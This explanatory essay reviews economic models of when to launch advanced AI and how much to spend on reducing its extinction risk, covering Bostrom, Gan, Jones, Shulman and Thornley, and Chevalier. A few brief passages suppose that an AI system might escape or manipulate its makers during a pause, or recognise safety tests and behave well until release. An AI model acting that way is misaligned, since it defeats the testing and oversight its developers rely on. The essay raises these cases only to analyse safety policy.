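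His timing model uses a constant yearly death rate m of 1/40 until launch. After a successful launch, life expectancy is L, or 1,400 years. If P(t) is the extinction risk from launching at time t, a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − P(t)) × L

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the time they can expect to live after it, multiplied by their chance of surviving until the launch.

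We can get a stopping condition from this by asking what one more year of waiting does.

- It adds a year of ordinary life.
- It brings a chance m of dying before the launch, which would have been worth (1 − P) × L years.
- It lowers the launch risk by some amount d, which adds d × L years.

Waiting pays if 1 + dL is greater than m(1 − P)L. Dividing by L gives

d > m(1 − P) − 1/L

The rule follows from Bostrom's equations, though he doesn't write it this way. When the risk is 20 percent, the right-hand side is 0.025 × 0.8 − 1/1,400, or 0.019. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 1.9 percentage points.

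His formula for the best launch date gives these delays, for different starting risks and different shares of the remaining risk that research removes each year:

| Risk today | 1% removed a year | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
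| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Waiting is pointless when progress is very slow, unless the risk is extreme, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. In each column, everyone who waits launches at the same risk, regardless of the starting risk. That risk is 69 percent in the first column, 19 percent in the second, 3.4 percent in the third and 1 percent in the last.

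The death rate of 1/40 makes these delays too short. It implies that 200 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78 percent. With that rate in the stopping condition, a year's wait at a risk of 20 percent pays if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.55 points instead of 1.9. (This is a correction to his input, not a figure of his.)

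A current death rate of 0.78 percent a year is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years, because most people alive now are far from old age and their death rate will rise. If it rises by 3.6 percent a year, the average is 40 years. With a starting risk of 20 percent and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best delay is then about eight years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch is 8 percent instead of 19. Even a planner who gives no weight to future generations may therefore want to wait much longer than Bostrom's table suggests.

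### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom also considers people who value later years less. With a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and an ordinary remaining life about 18, so the highest risk of death at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 to 44 percent. Discounting also makes waiting more attractive, because the centuries at stake count for less while the danger of dying at launch is immediate.

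A better life after the launch has the opposite effect, because people who expect life to become twice as good lose more from each year of delay. Once the later life is good enough, though, the chance of reaching it is almost all that matters, so making it even a thousand times better hardly changes the best date. The table extends the stopping condition to these cases. It gives the yearly cut in risk, in percentage points, above which waiting is worthwhile when the risk is 20 percent.

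| Assumption | Bostrom's death rate | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1.9 | 0.55 |
| 3% discounting | 1.3 | none |
| 3% discounting, later life twice as good | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 3% discounting, later life incomparably better | 4.4 | 3.0 |

"None" means that waiting is worthwhile for now even if the risk isn't falling, because few people die in the first year and most of the benefits of launching come in a future that is given little weight. For comparison, Binder's planner with a background hazard of 0.1 percent waits for any cut in risk above 0.08 points. Impatience can also favour an early launch, because if life afterwards will be much better, impatient people want that improvement soon.

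Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he tries a utility function in which each extra year adds a little less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics. If we apply that curvature to the length of life, a person would accept at most a 40 percent risk of death to double their remaining years, and so would refuse the coin flip. But they would still accept a risk of up to about 93 percent to go from 40 years to 1,400. Bostrom finds that this kind of caution lengthens the best delays and somewhat lowers the risk at launch, but doesn't change the general pattern.

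### Where a pause does most good

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases, one before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and one after it is built but while its makers hold it back. Researchers can study only weaker systems in the first phase, but in the second they can probe the AGI itself, limit what it does and use it to help with their work. He expects the second phase to bring very rapid progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, several years at roughly the first phase's pace, and very little progress after that.

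The stopping condition shows why this favours a short, late pause. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready and falls to 14 percent in three months, a rate of 24 points a year. That is far more than Bostrom's planner needs to justify waiting. If progress then slows to a tenth of the remaining risk each year, another year would cut the risk by only 1.4 points. At 14 percent risk, the death rate Bostrom assumes requires a cut of 2.1 points a year, so his planner launches. With the actual death rate, the required cut is only 0.6 points, so the planner keeps waiting.

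In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to speed up the first phase so that the pause, when research is most productive, begins sooner. This assumes that a system is harmless until it is launched. If it could escape or manipulate its makers during the pause, the most useful months for research would also be dangerous.

The death rate may change too. AI just short of AGI could spread biological weapons or set off a war, which would make a long pause more dangerous. Better medicine would make waiting safer. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. A 50-year delay would then expose them to no more risk of death than a delay of under ten years would today.

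A planner who waits can also learn how dangerous a system is. In another of his models, the planner starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50. Every time safety work removes another fifth of the risk, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If we ignore the safety work, one pass lowers the average from 50 to about 20 percent and a second pass lowers it to 12, while a failure on the first test raises it to 80. The planner should therefore launch early after passes and hold back after failures, rather than choose a date in advance.

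These tests are crude, and Bostrom says they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also rely on a system's failure rate reflecting how dangerous it is. A dangerous system that recognised a test and behaved well until its release would pass every time, and each pass would make the planner more confident that it was safe. Bostrom also stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge will change their decision because of the results.

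### Whose deaths count for more

The best date to launch AI depends on a person's current chance of dying. If launching now carries a 20 percent extinction risk, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying this year gains from a year's delay only if it cuts that risk by at least 3.9 percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should wait even if the risk isn't falling. Bostrom's model sets the death rate after a successful launch equal to theirs, so AI could not make their next year safer.

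Many social welfare functions give extra weight to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this favors launching advanced AI sooner, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and less time to wait for it to become safer. On his account, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

Giving more weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier AI launch if that means the old, who have few years left, and a later one if it means the young, who have lived only a few years. Bostrom rejects the second view with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a drug, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the child has the stronger claim. He prefers to judge by the total length of a life, which favours an earlier launch in rich countries because younger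 people there can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

A different view is that about seventy years make a full life, and living longer adds little. On this view, AI would offer less and the young would have the most to lose from a failed launch, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

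### What Bostrom concludes

He advises reaching AGI quickly, then being ready to slow down before full deployment, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, because it leaves out future generations, digital minds and other matters he considers important, and because he assumes in it that a single person could set the launch date.

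Real pauses could go wrong in ways the models omit. Pausing too early may make people unwilling to pause later. Work may move to military programmes or less careful countries, and chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that progress is dangerously fast when the pause ends. A pause may also become permanent. Bostrom worries least about a leading company using its own lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but carries more of these risks, and a worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since nobody could continue the work elsewhere.

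### Objections to counting only existing people's years

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper ignores most of what existing people want. He cares about later generations, as many others do, and the model gives that concern no weight. He also expects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, they would reject the question rather than answer 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He thinks that overruling this reaction on the grounds that people misjudge their own interests would be indefensible paternalism. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

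Critics on an online forum made the related point that even a little concern for the future would change the answer. One of them reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. If we repeat this with Bostrom's death rate, a starting risk of 20 percent, and a tenth of the remaining risk removed each year, the best delay for purely self-interested people is eight months. People who accept a 10 percent shorter life expectancy can wait almost 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. Life expectancy changes slowly with delay near its peak, so giving up a little of it allows a large reduction in risk.

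Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his final position, but may be part of a better view or one party in an imagined parliament of moral theories. He said philosophers normally work out what each position implies, as he had done for future generations in earlier papers. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. The paper's reply to the concern for children is that people also love their parents and grandparents, who would gain if AI came sooner.

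These answers support the exercise, but they don't justify using its dates to guide policy. Concern for parents can offset concern for living children, but a reckless launch offers nobody alive today a gain comparable to what every later generation could lose.

Other critics accepted the focus on existing people but disputed the assumed outcomes. Some pointed out that a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If every failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the threshold would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. Others objected that the main models treat AI as the only way to live much longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, and the paper tests that case, but it doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. If medicine alone halved the death rate in his model, the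 cut in risk needed to justify a year's wait would fall from 1.9 to 0.9 percentage points.

### What a pause costs in lost growth

Delaying AI can also reduce welfare when higher consumption is its only expected benefit. In his extension of Jones's first model, Houlden assumes that growth is 30 percent a year with AI and 2 percent whenever AI is off, and that AI carries an extinction risk of 1 percent a year. He assumes that a six-month pause for safety research lowers this annual risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the cases he tries, the pause reduces welfare slightly. It helps only if the curvature of utility is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. The gains are up to 3.3 percent of the value of the future, compared with losses of around 0.4 percent.

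A planner with low curvature gains most from the pause because they would run AI for much longer and so face the hazard for longer. A planner with high curvature switches AI off after a few years anyway, so a slightly lower hazard makes little difference.

Houlden then lets the planner choose the length of the pause. For cases where each year of pausing cuts the hazard by about 10 percent, his original table includes pauses of 5 and 13 years, which reduce it to 0.6 and 0.27 percent. In August 2025, he announced an error in the code behind this table. The code had found local optima, which are better than slightly shorter or longer pauses but not necessarily better than all others. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile in certain cases, but he left the old table in place, so the figures of 5 and 13 years are unreliable. This mistake is easy to make in this kind of problem because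 a short pause can sacrifice more growth than it is worth, while a long one makes AI safe enough to use for decades.

### When nobody knows how well safety research works

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its progress. According to Gan, he argued that this could give researchers another year or two to test AI systems and make them easier to understand and control. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer AI would become in that time. If the risk is 20 percent, then under the stopping condition with actual death rates, the first year of waiting must reduce it by a little over half a percentage point to be worthwhile. That is a small reduction, but nobody knows whether a year of research would achieve it.

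Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines what a regulator can promise without knowing this. It starts from the AI Futures Project's full-speed takeoff, which takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. The regulator wants to cap the hazard for the whole industry at about 4.9 percent a month without delaying any stage of development by more than 12 months, since a longer delay could let a foreign rival take the lead.

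Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the cap, so research has to halve it almost six times. If companies put all their computing power into safety, and research is as productive as in Gan's main scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, which is the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as in that scenario, no policy can meet both the hazard cap and the limit on delay.

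Gan then constructs a policy that can keep them if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. For the first year, companies stop improving their systems and put all their computing power into safety research. Their computing power doubles every six months, so by the end of the year they have four times as much. They can then follow the original development path with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If research is 69 percent as productive as assumed, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have got from AI services over five years.

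The loss of services falls quickly if the regulator knows that safety research works better. If it can rule out productivity below the assumed level, the policy of this type with the smallest loss starts with 7.5 months of safety research and gives up 4.1 percent of five-year services. It leaves a risk of 8 percent, whereas the policy with the larger loss would leave only 2 percent in that case. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable.

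All of these results rest on judgments. The 12-month deadline, like the takeoff figures, comes from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of research from the group's judgment that a system of government risk caps would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan chooses many of the other values for illustration.

Gan also lists lost services and remaining risk side by side, without specifying how bad a catastrophe would be relative to lost services. A planner has to make that judgment. Cutting the risk from 75 to 8 percent in exchange for 13 percent of five years' services is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be at least a fifth as bad as losing all those services. Almost anyone would agree that it is. But if the risk at full speed were only 10 percent, the same policy would cut it to about 0.6 percent for the same loss of services. To justify that loss, a catastrophe would have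 to be at least about 1.4 times as bad as losing all five years of services. Most people would still accept the trade-off, but the answer now depends more on the size of the initial risk.

At Gan's rate of learning, research with its usual share of computing power removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard each month, or nearly two-thirds a year. If we put that rate into Bostrom's formula and start from a risk of 75 percent, even Bostrom's planner would wait between three and four years. On these numbers, the rival's progress limits the delay long before the deaths of people alive now would outweigh the benefit of waiting.

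Gan and Bostrom disagree about when a pause should come. In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the beginning, when it lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. What researchers learn during that pause makes every later system safer, and waiting adds little risk because the first system isn't very dangerous. By month 16, a pause with the usual level of safety research increases the total risk, because the system is already dangerous and little of the takeoff remains to benefit from the research.

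Starting the pause later is clearly better only if we also assume that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and that half of the early knowledge is useless by then. The best starting date then moves to month 9, and the risk after the pause is 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start. Bostrom concludes that a late pause is best because he expects the best research to require the finished system and assumes in his model that nothing can go wrong before the launch.

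### Learning before a step that nobody can undo

Waiting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI safer, provided the planner learns something. Suppose a planner must choose between a safe option worth 100 and an AI worth 150 if it succeeds, and the AI's extinction risk is equally likely to be 10 or 60 percent. The average risk is 35 percent, so the AI has an expected value of 97.5 and the planner declines it. Now suppose a year of study would reveal the true risk without changing it, but would lower the expected value of using the AI by 2. If the risk is 10 percent, the planner uses the AI, for an expected value of 133. If it is 60 percent, the planner declines and keeps 100. The average is 116.5, compared with 100 without the study.

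Information about an AI's safety is so valuable before launch because the planner can't reverse a fatal mistake. A government can approve a drug or a car, watch for injuries and withdraw the product if it proves harmful. That isn't possible after an AI has killed everyone, but a planner who waits can still launch later.

Economists have applied this reasoning to new technologies in general. Gan cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) on adopting a technology while society is still learning about its harms. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who doesn't know how evidence of danger will arrive. According to Gan, they show that a speed limit that adapts to new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee.

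A speed limit lets people learn from a technology before it is widely used. This works for dangers that appear on a small scale, such as AI that helps criminals break into computers. It works much less well if the first clear sign of danger is a system that has already taken control. For that risk, the evidence has to come from tests and research before launch.

### Why racing companies launch too early

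Competing companies may launch at a time that none would choose if they decided together. Suppose two companies can each launch now, at an extinction risk of 20 percent, or wait a year and launch at 10 percent. Survival is worth 100 to each. Being first is worth another 40, which they split if they launch at the same time. The table shows the expected value for one company.

| | The other waits | The other launches now |
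|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 112 | 96 |
| Wait a year | 108 | 80 |

Each company does better by launching now, whatever the other does. So both launch and each gets 96, although each would have got 108 if both had waited. This happens even though neither company misjudges the risk or wants to gamble with extinction.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies this idea to three companies in the same takeoff scenario. When they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk. If they shared a limit on how much computing power each puts into improving its systems, chosen to serve all three companies' interests, the takeoff would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 percent. Each company has reason to go faster than that because it bears only part of the danger it creates and might lose the prize for being first. The contest for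 the prize explains more of the difference than the shared danger does, but partly because Gan sets the contest's strength so that the companies race at the assumed speed. The limit is also chosen without counting what customers lose during the longer wait.

Gan reports that Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting an industry into more companies moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In Gan's model, more competitors make each company keener to race, and if only one slows down, the others slow down only partly. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 requires safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before, though audits might make the companies more careful.

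Countries face the same problem, and a pause between them also becomes harder to enforce over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a rival six months behind, who agree to pause and to monitor each other. At first the rival would need 12 months to catch up in secret, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the rival would need less than six months. Under these assumptions the agreement can last almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. Bostrom's formula gives waits of 9 to 15 years when risk is high and progress is moderate, which would require a far more durable agreement.

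## How much to spend on reducing AI risk

A society that neither rejects nor delays AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending assumes that companies will build advanced AI, and its baseline counts only people alive today.

### A rule with three factors

People in the model divide their income between consumption and safety for several years. At the end of that period AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. Another dollar for safety means a little less consumption now and a slightly better chance of living out the rest of one's life. People should keep spending until the cost and the benefit are equal, which happens when

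safety spending / consumption = response of risk × size of risk × value of remaining life

- The response is the percentage by which risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent.
- The size of the risk is the extinction probability that remains after the spending.
- The value of remaining life is in years of present consumption. A life worth $10 million, divided by average American consumption of $56,000 a year, gives about 180.

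For a lower bound, Jones takes a response of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent. A response of 0.01 means that 1 percent more spending would lower the risk only from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The product is still 0.01 × 1 percent × 180, or 1.8 percent.

In his January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least that share of GDP. The March version changed this to "could be optimal". Its abstract says that spending 1 percent of GDP a year "can be justified" in most scenarios, whereas the draft called it optimal. The main numbers did not change. The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), keeps the softer wording.

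### From 1.8 percent to 15.8 percent

The full model replaces the guess about how risk responds to spending with a formula. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent and money can remove at most half of it. Each full year's GDP spent would remove half of the removable risk that remains. People spend for ten years, and γ is 2. They will be ten years older when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million. With discounting, that is about 122 years of consumption.

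The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the extinction risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best share is 8.3 percent.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn parameters, such as a risk between 0 and 2 percent and a removable share of that risk between none and all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that real spending would be worthwhile.

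Spending should be zero if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Starting from Jones's baseline, this happens if the share of the risk that spending can remove is five times smaller, the money is five times less effective, or the risk is ten times lower. Under his exact formula, the cutoff is a risk of about 0.24 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel implies an extinction risk of roughly 0.2 percent over the next ten years, if the earlier ratio of extinctions to lesser catastrophes holds. A planner who agreed with the panel's median expert and used Jones's formula would therefore spend nothing to prevent extinction.

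### Ten years of payments

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Giving up 15.8 percent of $56,000 for ten years costs each person about $88,000. This lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $7.5 million a life. Even eliminating all of the removable risk, which is half of the total, would be worth only $37,500.

The model appears to count the benefit of ten years of safety work but only one year of the consumption given up to fund it. It measures the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption, but the spending is a share of ten years' income. Dividing the value of life by ten puts both in ten-year terms. The table repeats Jones's calculation with that change. The second column shows his original results, except in the rows for 5 and 10 percent risk, which apply his formula to risks he didn't include.

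| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best share of GDP, Jones's formula | Best share, all years of cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Risk 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
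| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% | 4.9% |

So Jones's percentages belong to risks about ten times as large as the ones he attached them to. With the other baseline values unchanged, selfish spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. The lower bound of 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent a year for ten years. His simplest calculation doesn't have this problem. It takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death and spreads it over 20 years, which gives about 5 percent of GDP a year. But that is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, which nobody knows how to do.

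This is a weaker case than Jones makes, but it doesn't follow that spending should be zero. Someone who treated the 10 percent median from the latest survey of AI researchers as if it were a ten-year extinction risk would still give up 15.8 percent of GDP. Counting future people also makes a large difference. Jones includes only as many future people as there are people alive today, and values each newborn life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. That is far less weight than the total view gives them, but it is enough to justify spending 4.9 percent of GDP to reduce a 1 percent risk.

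### What a dollar of safety research buys

The response of risk to spending is the least supported by evidence of the three inputs. Economists have decades of wage data on the value of life, and forecasters have at least estimated the risk. For the response, Jones says only that 0.01 "seems plausible". In March he added a table of responses ranging from 0.058 to 0.70, but he calculated these from his formula rather than measuring them.

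A government also can't use the rule to decide whether to start spending. When spending is close to zero, raising it by 1 percent adds almost no money, so the response is close to zero however useful the first projects would be. The relevant measure is then how much risk each dollar removes.

If the United States spent $100 billion on AI safety over ten years, Jones's baseline assumptions imply that extinction risk would fall by about 0.0012 percentage points. That would save some 4,000 American lives in expectation, worth $31 billion. If the same spending instead removed a tenth of the removable risk, it would save 170,000 lives in expectation, worth nearly $1.3 trillion. The programme would be worth its cost under the second assumption but not the first, and there is no experimental evidence favouring either.

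There is reason to expect the first billions to reduce risk much more than Jones's formula allows. He assumes that removing half of the removable risk takes about $29 trillion, a year of American output. But few researchers know how to do this work, and a sudden rise in budgets might mostly raise their pay. Jones also assumes that spending never increases risk, although safety research could help a company release a more dangerous system sooner. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact right number, and the main reason to believe him is the uncertainty about how spending affects risk.

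### The Covid comparison

Jones notes in his abstract that the United States lost about 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic as people reduced their economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous, so he suggests that similar spending to reduce AI risk could be worthwhile.

The comparison supports less spending than it seems to. If a 0.3 percent risk justified spending 4 percent of one year's GDP, a 1 percent risk would justify about 13 percent, or 1.3 percent a year for ten years.

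It is also doubtful that 4 percent was a fair price. Jones accepts that nobody has shown it was the best amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that Americans would have paid 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid a 0.44 percent risk of dying from Covid. The 0.3 percent also covers deaths that happened despite the precautions, but the benefit of the precautions should be measured by the deaths they prevented.

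People who stayed at home during Covid also knew it made them safer, and they got most of the benefit themselves. Nobody can lower their own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe this way. But Covid mostly killed old people, and extinction would kill the young as well, so the average death would take away more years of life. This difference favours spending more on AI.

### Fifty thousand dollars or ten million

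The amount worth spending depends as much on the dollar value assigned to a life as on the size of the risk. US agencies use about $10 million per life. Writers on catastrophic risk often attribute a much lower value of $50,000 to the American judge Richard Posner, who applied cost-benefit analysis to such dangers in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*.

| | $50,000 a life | $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|
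| Value of avoiding a 1% risk of death, per person | $500 | $100,000 |
| The same for 340 million Americans | $170 billion | $34 trillion |
| Loss if all eight billion people died | $400 trillion | $80,000 trillion |

At $50,000, Jones's formula would justify spending only if the extinction risk were above 47 percent. If all ten years of cost were counted, no risk would be high enough to justify it.

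Low prices for human extinction still appear in work on AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, ranked scenarios in which people lose control of AI by their economic cost, and named Posner's book as one source of such estimates. Their scale ends with human extinction at about $550 trillion, or $69,000 for each person alive. This low figure doesn't affect the ranking, because extinction ranks as the worst outcome at any price, but it would badly mislead a government that used it to set a budget.

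A value of $50,000 for an American life is hard to defend, because the average American consumes more than that in a year and has decades left to live. A world average should be below $10 million, since most people are much poorer than Americans and can pay less for safety. But that lower figure reflects what people can afford, and a planner who adds up years of life would count everyone's years equally.

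### A budget that ignores distant generations

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue for more spending without relying on Jones's formula or any concern for the far future. They apply the ordinary cost-benefit test of US agencies to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and use Toby Ord's estimates to derive a risk of about 1.85 percent over ten years. This gives the average American a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

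They then cost a package of measures, including vaccine prototypes, a network that looks for new pathogens in waste water, arms control and AI safety research. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The package costs less than $400 billion over the decade.
2. It lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Among 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
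4. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even with a low value of life and a high discount rate. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think reducing the risk by 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with less cautious values for the other inputs, they estimate that the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

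Step 2 has the same weakness as Jones's response. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it probably is, but their claim is a judgement rather than a finding. The package would fail the test if it actually cut the risk by less than 0.06 points.

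Also, most of the money would go to biosecurity. Only up to $10 billion, or $1 billion a year, would go to AI safety and governance, so we can't infer much from the result about AI spending on the scale that Jones has in mind. But on the same assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by only about 1.5 in 100,000.

### Why not spend more for the sake of the future?

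On the total view, a large enough future justifies almost any present sacrifice for a tiny cut in extinction risk. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government acting on this view might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky fields, and build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would fund this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. They argue that no democracy could adopt such a policy and keep it, since most people care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

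They also argue that little would be lost by refusing it, because the best ways to prevent extinction already pass the ordinary test, and later measures add less once earlier ones have reduced the risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread, and a 10 percent chance that it then destroys civilisation, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first probability reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the second probability, the same laboratories reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

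The example shows that returns diminish, but the conclusion holds only if they diminish steeply. A planner who expects trillions of descendants would still want the last quarter point. The claim is most doubtful for AI, where the most effective measure might be a long delay that leaves people alive today much worse off. The democratic objection is stronger, because it holds even if the extra safety is real.

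Shulman and Thornley would let the government spend money for the sake of the far future, but only as much as citizens are willing to pay. Refuges that let a few survivors rebuild would save hardly anyone alive today, so they fail the ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans were willing to pay $5 a year each for the sake of later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley think people who want more spending should persuade their fellow citizens rather than use political influence to go further than voters would accept.

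### What asteroid defence reveals

The economist Judith Chevalier, who wrote the published comment on Jones's paper, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but she doubts that wage data and Covid show how much it is willing to pay. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), she looks instead at another danger that could kill everyone.

By a generous count, the United States has spent perhaps $3 billion finding asteroids and testing how to deflect them. She puts the yearly risk of an asteroid that would devastate the country at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers each American's risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000 and saves roughly 4,000 lives in expectation. The cost is about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

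If that were the true value of a life, the first dollar of AI safety spending would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4 percent by Jones's formula, or about 24 percent counting all the years of cost.

But the price of saving a life isn't the most that people would pay to save it. A $20 vaccine that saves a child doesn't show that the parents value the child at $20. Low spending is evidence of a low value only if the government could have saved more lives at a similar price and chose not to. Chevalier assumes this by supposing that each further dollar would work as well as the last. She notes that the implied value would be higher if returns diminish. They may well diminish after a successful deflection test, since we would learn less from a second test than from the first.

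Opinion polls also suggest that people care about extinction risk. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority, and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. She offers two explanations for the gap between this support and actual spending: people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may be unable to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. Judging this is harder for AI, because nobody can calculate its risk the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

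Countries can also rely on others to reduce the risk. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid risk, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. Chevalier warns that the problem could be worse with AI, because if the United States restricted its own companies, a poorer country with more to gain from quick growth might develop AI faster and cancel part of the benefit.

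### Current spending and the case to economists

Shulman and Thornley estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Their figure relies on Ord's estimate of $10 to $50 million for 2020 and is too old to describe 2026. The summary of *The Economics of p(doom)* describes spending as "close to zero dollars", but this is a complaint, not a measured figure. Any newer total would depend on what counts as safety spending, because work that stops a model from deceiving its users also makes it a better product.

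The comparison with the models holds despite this uncertainty. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year. If spending had grown a hundredfold from $100 million, it would be $10 billion, or 0.03 percent of GDP. That is far below Jones's figures, but ten times the amount for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package. Whether the world spends too little on AI safety therefore depends on which argument one accepts and on total spending, which is too uncertain to quote with confidence.

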